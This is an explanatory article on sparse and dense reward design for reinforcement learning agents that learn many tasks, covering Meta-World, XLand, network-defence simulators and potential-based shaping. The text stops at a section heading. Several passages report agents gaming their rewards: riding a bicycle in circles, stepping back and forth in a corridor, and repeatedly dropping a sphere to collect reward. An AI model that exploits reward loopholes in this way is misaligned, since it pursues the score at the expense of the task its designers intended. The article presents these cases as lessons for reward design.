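# Sparse and dense rewards for reinforcement learning agents that must master many tasks

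## What a reward function is, and what changes with many tasks

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. A person or another program supplies a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number for what it does or for the state it reaches. The agent learns from these numbers without being told which action was right. Its behavior depends heavily on the reward function, and researchers disagree about how to write one. A sparse reward depends only on whether the agent has met the goal, while a dense reward differs from step to step and so guides the agent along the way. The disagreement matters more when one agent must master dozens, thousands or millions of tasks, because every task needs a reward.

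### The learning loop

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) presents a simulated task in which a robot arm must put a block on a mark. At each step the agent observes the state, which here means the positions and speeds of the gripper and the block. It then chooses an action made up of four numbers: three move the gripper through space and one opens or closes it. The simulator computes the next state, and the reward function produces a number. This loop runs 25 times a second. One complete attempt, or rollout, lasts 50 steps, which is two seconds.

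The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network. In symbols it is π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training changes the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. "More reward" means reward over the whole rollout, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … 

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) defines the agent's aim as maximizing the expected return, which is the average return over all the ways a rollout might go.

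The simplest reward for the arm is a success condition, a yes-or-no test of whether the block is on the mark. Write b for the position of the block and m for the position of the mark:

r = 1 if b is within 5 cm of m, and 0 otherwise.

With γ at 0.99, an arm that keeps the block on the mark for the last ten of the fifty steps gets a return of about 6.4. A faster arm that keeps it there for the last thirty gets about 21.3. An arm that grips the block, lifts it and drops it just short of the mark gets 0, the same as an arm that never touches it. Plappert and colleagues give a reward of 0 for success and −1 otherwise, which ranks rollouts of equal length in the same order.

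Early in training this causes trouble. The arm moves more or less at random, nearly every rollout earns the same return, and the agent has nothing to tell a promising attempt from a hopeless one. A shaped reward adds guidance to the success condition. Let h be the position of the gripper, let near(x, y) be a number that is 1 when two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and let held be 1 while the gripper has hold of the block and 0 otherwise. Then one could write:

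r = 10 if b is within 5 cm of m; otherwise r = near(h, b) + held + 5 × held × near(b, m).

The three terms cover reaching, grasping and carrying. The reward climbs to about 1 as the gripper arrives at the block and to at least 2 when it takes hold. It passes 4.5 when near(b, m) reaches one half, and jumps to 10 when the block reaches the mark. Almost any change in behaviour now changes the score. But somebody had to decide that a grip is worth 1 and carrying 5. Added terms can also change which behaviour scores best, unless they take a special form called potential-based shaping.

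Real shaped rewards are more complicated than this. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of 50 tasks for one simulated arm. Its reward for picking up and placing an object has the same outline, but the bonus for carrying applies only while the gripper is within 2 cm of the object and the object is more than 1 cm up. The formula contains roughly ten such hand-picked numbers. The reward reaches its maximum when the object is within 5 cm of the target, but the benchmark's separate success condition allows 7 cm, so the arm can complete the task without earning the maximum reward.

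### Three questions inside "sparse versus dense"

The arm's two rewards differ in several ways at once, and arguments about sparse and dense rewards often run these together. It helps to ask separately how often the reward varies, what it measures (the result or the route to it), and who or what writes it. The answers can combine in almost any way:

| Reward for the arm | How often it varies | What it measures | Who or what writes it |
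|---|---|---|---|
| 1 when the block is on the mark | Rarely | Result | Engineer |
| Minus the distance from block to mark | Whenever the block moves | Result | Engineer |
| 1 at the first firm grip | Rarely | Route | Engineer |
| Reaching, grasping and carrying terms | Every step | Route and result | Engineer or language model |
| Score from a model trained on people's ratings of whole attempts | Once per attempt | Whatever the raters cared about | Model trained on data |

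Only reward frequency has a standard kind of measurement. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) represent a task as a network of states joined by possible moves, and define reward density as the share of moves that earn more than the base reward, which is usually zero. Rewards are sparse when that share is far below 1. The definition has no cut-off, so it can be used to rank tasks by density but not to divide them into sparse and dense.

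Density also doesn't measure how hard a task is. On a small map with 101 moves, three of them rewarded, Molinghen and Lenaerts blocked up to four unrewarded moves. This raised the density, but an agent moving at random reached the exit less often. They also gave agents in a grid world a bonus for crossing a laser beam, delayed by zero to four steps. Density stayed the same, but the agents learned better policies when the bonus came sooner. These toy worlds are enough for a counterexample, but they don't show how often density is a poor measure of difficulty in larger tasks.

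Rewards differ in how much they measure the route rather than the result, as the history of the Meta-World benchmark shows. Its original reward, as McLean and colleagues describe it, led the arm through a fixed sequence: move above the object, go down, close the gripper, rise high enough to clear any wall, travel to a point above the goal, and go down again. The benchmark's developers later replaced it with rewards that they wanted to be "minimally opinionated", so that the arm's motions would come from the success condition and not from the reward function. People wrote both versions, and both are dense, but the later one prescribes less of the route.

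*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments by Luo, Luo and colleagues, treats the density of a reward and its source as independent dimensions. Dense rewards can come from people or programs. *R^2E* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, compares a success-only reward with dense rewards from the researchers who built the test environments and from programs that use language models to write reward code. Sparse rewards can be hand-written or learned. In *RDA* (2026), another paper on automated reward design, both the sparse and the dense baseline come from the benchmarks' human developers. Developers commonly train chatbots against a learned model of human preferences, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) classes that reward as very sparse because the score arrives at the end of the text.

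A reward can be sparse in two ways, and either can occur without the other. In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) call a reward *spatially sparse* when few behaviours earn high reward, and *temporally sparse* when it comes only after a long sequence of actions, so that the agent must work out which actions mattered.

Suppose the mark is in the middle of a 30 cm square of table and the block comes to rest at a random point in that square. With a tolerance of 5 cm, about 9 attempts in 100 succeed. With a tolerance of 1 cm, about 3 in 1,000 do. Tightening the tolerance makes the reward spatially sparser without changing its timing. Now suppose the engineer removes the tolerance and scores each rollout once, at the end, by the final distance between block and mark. Attempts that leave the block in different places now mostly get different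 scores, so there is little spatial sparsity, but the reward is sparse in time because the arm gets only one score for fifty actions. A success test at the end of the rollout is sparse in both senses. In the mathematical model that Vastola and Rajan analyse, spatial sparsity is by far the more harmful of the two.

### From one task to many

Luo and colleagues separate the environment, meaning the arm, the table and the physics, from the task, whose main component is the reward function. One environment can therefore support any number of tasks. Multi-task training trains a single policy on many tasks together, aiming to maximise its average expected return across them. The policy takes an extra input z that identifies the current task, so it is written π(a | s, z). In Meta-World, z can be just a label for one of the 50 tasks.

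A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes a description of the goal itself as an input. For the arm, g is the position of the mark. *ACDC* (2026), a paper on training robot arms this way, gives the usual form of the reward. One function extracts from the state whatever the goal describes (here, the block's position), and the reward depends on whether that is within a tolerance of g. The same line of code then works for every mark on the table. Plappert and colleagues designed their environments so that a training program can also recompute the reward of a past step for a different goal. All of this applies to the shaped reward too, because its formula contains m as a variable, so neither reward has to be rewritten when the mark moves.

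Other changes do require extra work. Yu and colleagues distinguish parametric variation, such as a new target position, from non-parametric variation, such as the difference between reaching for a puck and opening a window, where changing a parameter can't turn one task into the other. They test multi-task agents on the tasks they trained on, and use a separate protocol to train agents on 45 tasks and measure how quickly they adapt to five others.

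When an agent must learn many tasks, their rewards also need to be comparable. If success on one task is worth 1,000 and on another 10, an agent that maximises the average gains most by working on the first. In the original Meta-World rewards, the per-step reward for placing an object rose to about 1,200, whereas the later rewards stay between 0 and 10 on every task. McLean and colleagues trained several multi-task methods with both sets. On ten tasks, the new rewards raised the success rate of PaCo from 26.2% to 73.6% and that of Soft Modularization from 71.4% to 84.9%. They think the more even scale is probably the reason, though the two sets also differ in other ways. A success condition largely avoids the problem because the reward is 1 or 0 on every task, but returns can still differ because some tasks take longer.

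A task space is the set of all tasks that a task generator or goal language can express. It can be far larger than any list a person could write. For example, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated world where goals are logical combinations of simple relations such as "near" and "holding". Open-ended learning means training on a large and changing supply of such tasks to develop broad competence.

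Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, propose a stricter test. A process is open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something the observer considers new. Endlessly moving a target would pass this test only for an observer who considers each new position new. They also point out that if designers cannot anticipate the tasks, they cannot supply the reward functions in advance. Something must then generate the reward along with the task.

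### From the block to the drawer

Suppose the arm must now open a drawer. In the success condition, b becomes the position of the drawer handle and m the position where the handle should end up. The test keeps its form, and in Meta-World the only number that changes is the tolerance, from 7 cm to 3 cm. The test requires the handle's position, which is easy to get in a simulator but much harder to get from a camera pointed at a real drawer.

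The shaped reward has to be redesigned. Yu and colleagues reward the drawer task with two equally weighted terms, one for how close the handle is to its open position and one for how close the gripper is to the handle. In the gripper's term, horizontal errors count three times as much as vertical ones. This reward drops the block task's conditions for gripping and lifting. The original rewards were made by trimming the block formula, deleting the steps that a new task did not need. According to McLean and colleagues, this worked reasonably well for some tasks, but for others no amount of optimising the reward would have produced a policy that often succeeded. A set of 50 mostly separate functions replaced the original rewards.

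A language model can write the reward from an engineer's description of the drawer task, but the reward still needs to be checked. Eureka, one of the systems in the *R^2E* comparison, generates candidate rewards in batches and refines the best one in each batch. It has to train an arm on the candidates to find out which is best. A learned reward may have no formula to rewrite, but its model needs demonstrations or judgements of drawers being opened, unless what it learned from other tasks carries over.

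Researchers who want one agent for many tasks can therefore use sparse rewards that only check the goal, dense rewards that a person or a language model writes to guide the agent, or rewards learned from examples, demonstrations or human judgements. These three options differ in how much work it takes to specify each new task, whether agents can find a reward they rarely receive, how well the trained agent handles new tasks, and how easily it can collect the reward without doing the task.

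## The case for sparse rewards that check a goal

Engineers wrote 50 shaped rewards for Meta-World and later replaced them with 50 better ones, but no team could do that for a million tasks. Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency (NSA), want one agent that can defend many computer networks against many attacks. In *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, they argue that it is "not feasible to manually tailor reward functions" for every behaviour in a large set.

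Supporters of sparse rewards propose a goal language. An engineer writes tests for a small number of facts, plus rules for combining the facts into goals. Every goal then has a reward, which the agent receives when the goal is true. With only ten tests, one for each of ten facts, the engineer gets 45 goals that require two facts at once and 120 that require three. The same tests can also score an old attempt against a new goal, and a method called hindsight experience replay uses this to learn from failures.

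Supporters of sparse rewards also argue that a test of the result leaves the agent free to find its own route. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, object that dense rewards set "potentially arbitrary numerical equivalences" between situations and actions. Someone has to decide how many infected machines are as bad as one needless repair, and the agent will act on that number even if it was a guess. Supporters also argue that tests returning 0 or 1 keep the rewards for all tasks on one scale.

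### XLand's single reward formula

DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, took this idea further than earlier work. Its players move through a simulated 3D world of floors and ramps, carrying cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Up to three players share a world. Each sees the world from its own position and a description of its own goal, but not the other players' goals or its own reward.

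The vocabulary consists of atomic predicates, which are yes-or-no tests of one physical relation in the current state. The relations are near, on, see and hold, and they apply to objects, players and floors. For instance, near(purple sphere, opponent) equals 1 when an opponent is close to a purple sphere and 0 otherwise. Stooke and colleagues had about 200 predicates, counting negations.

A goal is a list of options, and each option is a list of predicates. The player must make every predicate in an option true, but any one option will do. Logicians call this "or over and" pattern disjunctive normal form. Any statement built from "and", "or" and "not" has an equivalent in this form, so the fixed pattern doesn't limit what a goal can express. If φᵢⱼ(s) is the value of the j-th predicate of option i in state s, the reward is:

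r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

The minimum over an option's predicates is 1 only when all of them are true, and the maximum over the options is 1 when at least one option passes.

One goal that Stooke and colleagues use as an example has two options. The first is to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere. The second is to be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. Suppose the agent stands empty-handed beside the yellow sphere and is looking at an opponent who carries a black cube:

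| Option | Value of each predicate | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First | I hold a purple sphere: 0; I am near a yellow sphere: 1 | 0 |
| Second | I am near a yellow sphere: 1; I see the opponent: 1; the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere: 1 | 1 |

The larger of the two minimums is 1, so the agent earns 1. If the opponent then picks up the yellow sphere, the last predicate and the reward both drop to 0, even though the agent hasn't moved. The agent can earn the reward again by picking up a purple sphere and staying close to the opponent. Nobody had to write a reward for this particular goal. The same formula works for hide and seek, where the seeker's goal is see(me, opponent) and the hider's is not(see(opponent, me)).

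An XLand episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns the reward at every step on which its goal holds. Its undiscounted return is therefore the number of those steps. This kind of reward need not be rare. An agent that has to be near a purple sphere, and starts beside one, earns reward from the first step by standing still. In hide and seek, exactly one of the two players earns reward at each step.

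Stooke and colleagues define a game's exploration difficulty as the fraction of all possible combinations of true and false predicates in which no player earns a reward. It is 0 for hide and seek, 1/4 for a game in which two players compete to bring a cube to their own floor, and 1/2 for a cooperative game in which both must bring a yellow pyramid and a yellow sphere together. The measure can badly understate how hard a goal is to reach physically. In one puzzle, the agent has to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one without putting them near each other. The goal has only three predicates, but very few arrangements of the cubes satisfy them, and the trained agent shuffled the cubes for about 50 seconds before it happened on one. How often an agent earns a goal-based reward therefore depends on both the goal and the starting position, so the formula alone isn't enough to predict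 it.

### Choosing among 10³⁷ games

In XLand, a game gives each player a goal, and a task combines a game with a world and the other players' behaviour. Stooke and colleagues calculate that if goals have up to three options of three predicates each, there are more than 10¹⁸ different goals and more than 10³⁷ two-player games. This lower bound assumes that each predicate can be made true independently of the others. A nine-by-nine-tile world can have more than 10¹⁶ layouts. The agents saw only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the last generation played 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, and each agent trained for 200 billion steps.

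Any given agent would learn little from most of these tasks, because it either does them easily or never earns any reward. A filter therefore tests each candidate task before the agent trains on it. The agent and a control policy that acts at random each try the task ten times. The task passes if the agent seldom scores high but nearly always beats the random policy, and the random policy scores badly. For example, the filter might require that the agent never score above 450 out of 900 points, that it beat the random policy by at least 2 points every time, and that the random policy average less than 5 points.

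The thresholds change too. Several agents train side by side, each with its own thresholds. When one agent is clearly worse than another, a slightly altered copy of the better one replaces it. Over time this moved training towards stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with fewer options, although nobody had programmed that shift.

The agents needed this help. When Stooke and colleagues removed the filter from a later stage of training, the agent's 10th-percentile score across tasks fell by about 65%. The plain reward also discourages experiments early in training, because an agent that already earns 1 per step may lose it by touching anything. For the first two of five generations, the team instead rewarded agents for making the goal true, then false, then true again, a method they call self reward-play. Agents trained with both this method and the filter earned at least some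 reward on 84% of test tasks after 16 billion steps, while an agent trained without either learned nothing useful.

The 0-or-1 reward was not enough to train an agent from scratch, even with billions of simulator steps. But the substitute required no new specification, because a program can negate any goal in the language. This gave the designers an aid to exploration for every task at once, which separately written rewards would not have done.

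### What the XLand agents could do

Stooke and colleagues tested the agents zero-shot, meaning on new tasks with no further training. The test set paired 1,678 combinations of game and world with seven different co-players. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the tasks. After the team removed tasks that a person could not do either, such as making an unwilling opponent pick something up, it earned some reward on all the rest. This is a low standard, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough to meet it.

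Scores were harder to compare across tasks because the best possible return varies widely, even though every step gives a reward of 0 or 1. The team therefore divided each score by that of the best mixture of agents trained so far. By this measure, the final agent scored 82% at the tenth percentile of tasks and 112% at the median. Scores can exceed 100% because the baseline is other agents' performance, which may be far from perfect.

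The team also designed 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag, and kept them out of training. The final agent averaged 585 points out of 900. One of these tasks shows how a goal test leaves the agent free to find its own method. The agent had to keep a sphere from touching the floor at the bottom of a slope, without holding it. An agent from the fourth generation repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, collecting reward while it was in the air. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and pinned it against a wall with its body. A shaped reward for pushing the sphere uphill might have ruled out the repeated dropping, but it could also have ruled out pinning the sphere to the wall.

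The agent clearly failed at some tasks. When an object lay across a chasm, the agent fell in, because none of its training worlds had contained a place with no way out. It could build one ramp but not several in a row. It also failed to lead another player to a chosen floor, even when that player was programmed to follow it. Another 100 million steps of training, which took about half an hour, raised its score on a selection of the hand-designed tasks from 39% to 77% of the maximum. Agents trained from scratch with the same training budget scored 9% and earned nothing on most of the tasks.

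XLand is strong evidence that one reward formula can work for a vast range of tasks, and that the resulting agent can handle many tasks it was not trained on. The team removed the filter, self reward-play, the population of agents and a special part of the neural network to see what each contributed, but they never replaced the goal reward with a shaped one, so XLand is only weak evidence that sparse rewards are better than dense ones. The results may be due mostly to the breadth of the training tasks.

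### Goals as data, and goals with an order

XLand isn't public, and a single training run of AdA, the agent that followed it, takes five weeks. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) therefore built *XLand-MiniGrid*, a free, much simpler version on a flat grid. It encodes a goal, such as "red circle next to green circle", as a few integers. The first identifies which test to run, and the others identify which objects to run it on.

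A generator creates each task by picking a goal, then adding rules that produce the objects the goal needs. For example, one rule might turn a blue pyramid and a purple square into a red circle when they are placed next to each other. The generator also adds misleading rules that use up a necessary object and make the task impossible. Nikulin and colleagues generated up to three million tasks for each of their larger benchmarks. Specifying one more reward this way takes practically no work, although an agent may still need a long chain of correct moves to earn it.

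XLand's goals have another limit: each describes a single moment. They can't express "open the drawer, then put the block inside, and never touch the glass". Linear temporal logic, which dates from 1977, can. It starts from propositions, which are yes-or-no facts like XLand's predicates, and adds operators for time, including "eventually", "always" and "until". The drawer instruction becomes:

always(not touching the glass) and eventually(drawer open and eventually(block in drawer))

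A labelling function lists the propositions that are true at each step, and the formula is true or false of the whole sequence. Suppose the arm opens the drawer at step 20 and puts the block in at step 45. The formula is true if the arm stayed clear of the glass throughout, but a single touch at step 30 makes it false.

Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) prefer such formulas to instructions in ordinary language, which are easier to write but can be ambiguous and hard to check. A formula is unambiguous about how its propositions fit together, but someone still has to write the code that decides whether the arm has touched the glass. In *SpecRLBench*, their set of 19 simulated environments for robots and simpler agents, this code reads positions and contacts directly from the simulator.

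When researchers train one policy to follow many formulas, they usually want it to maximise the probability that a rollout satisfies its formula. If satisfying the formula is also the reward, the agent gets a single yes or no for an entire attempt, which is sparse in both space and time. The benchmark by Guo and colleagues returns a reward of zero by default and lets each user devise a training reward, shaped or not, while the formula serves as the test of success. This weakens the link between goal languages and sparse rewards, because a designer can state a million goals in a formal language and still train on a denser reward.

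Agents also have trouble following new formulas. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) compared six recent methods on the same code. Some methods break a formula into subgoals and pursue them one at a time. That makes learning easier but leaves the agent short-sighted. If it is told to visit a green zone and then a blue one, it may go to the nearest green zone even if another is right beside the blue one. Methods that use more of the formula can plan ahead, but they struggle as the number of propositions grows. The methods that handle many propositions better depend on environment-specific functions that remove irrelevant details from the agent's observations. So although a goal language reduces the engineering needed for rewards, some of that work moves to these functions.

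### Goals and metrics for network defence

Molina-Markham and colleagues applied XLand's approach to a more practical problem. In their simulator, a defender protects a network of up to 200 machines while ordinary users work and an attacker tries to steal data, hold files to ransom or flood a server with traffic. The defender can isolate a machine, wipe and reinstall it, move it, or shift it to a honey network, a decoy where the attacker can do no harm. Each task consists of a network, its users and attacker, and a goal for the defender.

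The goals are written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. Each task has a goal that is true or false at the end of the episode and a metric that the defender should keep low. In the most demanding pair of goal and metric, the goal is that the attacker has declared victory without compromising any real machine, which means that a decoy has fooled it. The metric is the number of actions the defender takes divided by the number of steps it must survive, plus a penalty for disrupting users.

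If x is the value of the metric, the reward at the end of the episode is:

r = ½e^(−x²) + ½ if the goal is met, and ½e^(−x²) if it is not.

| Metric x | Reward, goal met | Reward, goal not met |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| −1 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

The reward stays between 0 and 1 on every task. An episode that meets the goal scores above 0.5, and one that misses it scores at most 0.5, so the defender can't make up for a missed goal by keeping the cost of its actions low. The formula squares x, so a metric of −1 oddly earns the same reward as a metric of 1. Molina-Markham and colleagues describe lower values of x as heavier penalties, but the metrics they list are costs to minimise, so higher values are worse. A defender that does nothing can also score 0.5 on some tasks, because it misses the goal without incurring any cost.

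This reward is sparse in time, because the agent gets it once per episode. It is less sparse in space than XLand's, because for 31 of the 43 pairs in the study the metric varies with the number of actions, the disruption to users or both, so two failed attempts can earn different rewards. For the other 12 pairs, the metric is fixed at zero and the reward can only be 1 or 0.5.

The list of pairs shows that a goal language can produce many tasks from a few terms. Five types of action, each with or without the condition that no real machine is compromised, make ten goals. Pairing each goal with each of four metrics gives 40 pairs, and the researchers added three more. They built all 43 from about 16 terms.

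The same list is evidence against the claim that goal tests leave the agent free to choose how it reaches the goal. Forty of the 43 pairs require a particular type of action, and another requires the defender to take some action. Pair 2, for example, is satisfied once the defender has tried to isolate a suspicious machine, even if the attacker goes on to take over the network. Only the last two pairs describe just the outcome. Molina-Markham and colleagues use the action-based goals as lessons, to teach the defender its tools before it faces the full problem. That is sensible, but the choice of goals then gives the defender the same kind of guidance as a shaped reward.

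### What the defenders learned

Not all of the 43 stated goals were learnable. The researchers took the 11 pairs that differed most, trained on each separately, and kept the six that the agent could "reasonably master". They used those six to compare five ways of presenting the goal to the agent and found no significant difference.

In another experiment, training covered all 43 pairs, from the easiest to the hardest. The average reward reached 0.75, and the attacker compromised a real machine in 10% of episodes. The average is hard to interpret, because an agent that met its goal only half the time, at no cost, would also score 0.75. As in XLand, the order of the tasks mattered a great deal. Training in the reverse order never got past the opening stages, and training on several versions of a goal, from easy to hard, gave a 26% higher average reward than training on the hardest version alone.

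On a network of 200 machines, a defender that had never trained against a denial-of-service attack stopped it more effectively than one trained only against that attack. In this type of attack, a single machine floods the network with traffic. The first defender had trained on a changing mix of tasks that included data theft and ransomware. The study's list of attacks also includes the distributed version, in which many machines do the flooding, so the new attack may have resembled something in training. When there was no attack, defenders trained on a fixed task gave users better service than those trained on changing tasks.

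The comparison supports training on many tasks, but it doesn't test sparse rewards against dense ones, because both defenders trained with a sparse reward. Molina-Markham and colleagues acknowledge that they "did not extensively explore dense reward functions". They write that poorly designed dense rewards have performed worse than sparse ones, but the citation for this is missing, with only a question mark in brackets in its place. They chose sparse rewards mainly because these are simpler to implement as the number of tasks grows.

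Even that reason is weaker than it looks, because their own framework can evaluate the metric at every step, which turns the same goal and metric into a dense reward. The scaling problem comes from tailoring each reward by hand, and a goal language avoids that work for both sparse and dense rewards.

### Sparse against dense in the same networks

Bates and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, ran the comparison that the MITRE and NSA study lacks. They trained defenders with five rewards in two simulators. Yawning Titan is a simple chain of 2 to 50 machines, and MiniCAGE is a company network with 13. To compare the defenders fairly, they counted the most machines compromised at any point during each step, whatever reward the defender had trained on. Lower is better:

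| Reward at each step | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested |
| Dense reward with extra penalties for costly actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |

The worst outcome in Yawning Titan is the loss of every machine, and in MiniCAGE it is an attack on the key operational server. The +1 in MiniCAGE also requires the attacker to be confined to the ordinary users' part of the network.

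In Yawning Titan, the two rewards for a clean network easily outperform the others. Neither penalizes repairs, yet in MiniCAGE the defenders trained on the simple +1 reward used the repair action less than those trained on the standard dense reward. The reward that only penalizes disaster is just as sparse but performs worst of all. Bates and colleagues explain that disasters become rare as the defender improves, which leaves it less and less to learn from.

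The MiniCAGE result is closer and more mixed. The simple +1 reward has the best average, but in the worst 5% of cases, defenders trained with it lost 3.11 machines, compared with 2.02 for those trained with the dense reward. They also let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03, but gave it far fewer chances to gain high-level access there. The better choice of defender depends on which harm matters more to the owner.

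The dense reward wins in one case from an earlier version of the work, *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025). In that case, the defender moved before the attacker and had no decoys. The attacker struck successfully on 90% of steps, so the network could be clean at the end of a step only about one time in ten. With ten machines, the sparse reward led to a score of −3.91 and the dense reward to −1.76, where 0 is perfect. With 50 machines, the scores were −12.68 and −8.30. Once the defender could place decoys, it could keep the network clean, and the sparse reward won at every size. The goal and the reward were the same in both cases, and only the chance of earning the reward differed.

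Each defender in these experiments trained on one network with one goal, so the results don't directly test the claim about many tasks. Bates and colleagues also don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general. Their episodes begin with a clean or nearly clean network, so the defender starts in or near the rewarded state and has to learn to stay there. An agent that takes its goals from a large goal language will often start far from the state it has to reach.

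## The case for dense rewards written to guide the agent

An engineer who wants an arm to put a block on a mark knows that the gripper must reach the block first, and that carrying the block closer to the mark usually helps. A sparse reward doesn't contain this knowledge, so the agent has to rediscover it by trial and error. Supporters of dense rewards consider that a waste of experience, especially when the agent starts far from its goal. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, point out that even the best general-purpose exploration methods must visit every state at least once in the worst case, because the reward could be anywhere. A reward that guides the agent toward the goal can remove much of that search. They write that most engineers in practice put what they know about a task into its reward function instead of using a dedicated exploration method.

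The idea predates reinforcement learning. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed teaching animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simple actions. The main risk is that the agent will learn to collect the guiding rewards and neglect the task.

### When a bonus for progress backfires

Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the risk with a corridor of four squares and a goal beyond the right-hand end. The agent loses 1 point for each move within the corridor and gains 100 for the move into the goal. If it starts in the first square, its best return is 97, which it gets by going straight to the goal.

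Suppose the designer tries to speed up learning by adding 3 points for every move to the right. A move right now earns 2 points and a move left still loses 1, so stepping right and then back earns 1 point. Going straight to the goal earns 106. But an agent that first steps back and forth 100 times earns 206, and without a time limit it can always earn more by delaying the goal further.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) made this mistake in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward whenever it headed towards the goal and losing nothing when it turned away.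 Shaped rewards in games and driving have had similar loopholes.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's usual reward plus:

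F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting (γ = 1), this is just the change in potential. The agent gains points when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same number when it moves back. In the corridor, let the four squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and let the goal also have 9. A move right within the corridor still earns a bonus of 3, but a move left now costs an extra 3:

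| Behaviour | Original return | With 3 points per move right | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step right and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 100 steps right and back, then to the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

Each return in the last column is exactly 9 more than the original, so the order is the same. The reason is that almost everything cancels. Over a rollout that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms sum to:

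(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps, only the two ends are left:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), the potential of the state where it starts. The other term shrinks to zero in a rollout that never ends, if the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. If rollouts do end, the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero. Skipping this step can break the guarantee, because an arm whose rollouts stop after 50 steps, for example, would earn a little extra reward based on where it ended up.

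The same result follows from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of what comes next. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. Then:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here R is the task's reward, E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

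Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for an agent whose reward is R + F, so the value of each action in the shaped task is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in state s, shaping doesn't change which action is best. Klassen notes that the value of any other policy shifts by the same amount. A policy that is nearly optimal with the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal without it.

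According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that only potential-based terms are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when the designer knows nothing else about the task. Skalse and colleagues (2022) later characterised all the changes to a reward that preserve a task's optimal policies.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives the shaping reward updates its estimates of each action's value in the same way as an agent that receives no shaping reward but starts with estimates based on Φ. Potential-based shaping therefore acts like a set of initial estimates, which the agent can correct through experience.

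Most shaped rewards don't have this form, including the block-on-a-mark reward with terms for reaching, grasping and carrying. That reward gives the arm about 4.5 points on every step that it holds the block at the point where near(b, m) is one half. The arm still earns more by finishing, because it gets 10 points on every step that the block is on the mark. But if each rollout ended at the first success, holding the block short of the mark for three steps would earn more than finishing. An engineer could avoid this by using the three guiding terms as a potential. The arm would then earn credit for a grip once and lose it when it let go.

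Gupta and colleagues write that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and usually hand-tune rewards that may be biased. Jeon, Heim and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that good shaping can make learning much faster, but that a naive reward can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants.

### Finding a useful potential

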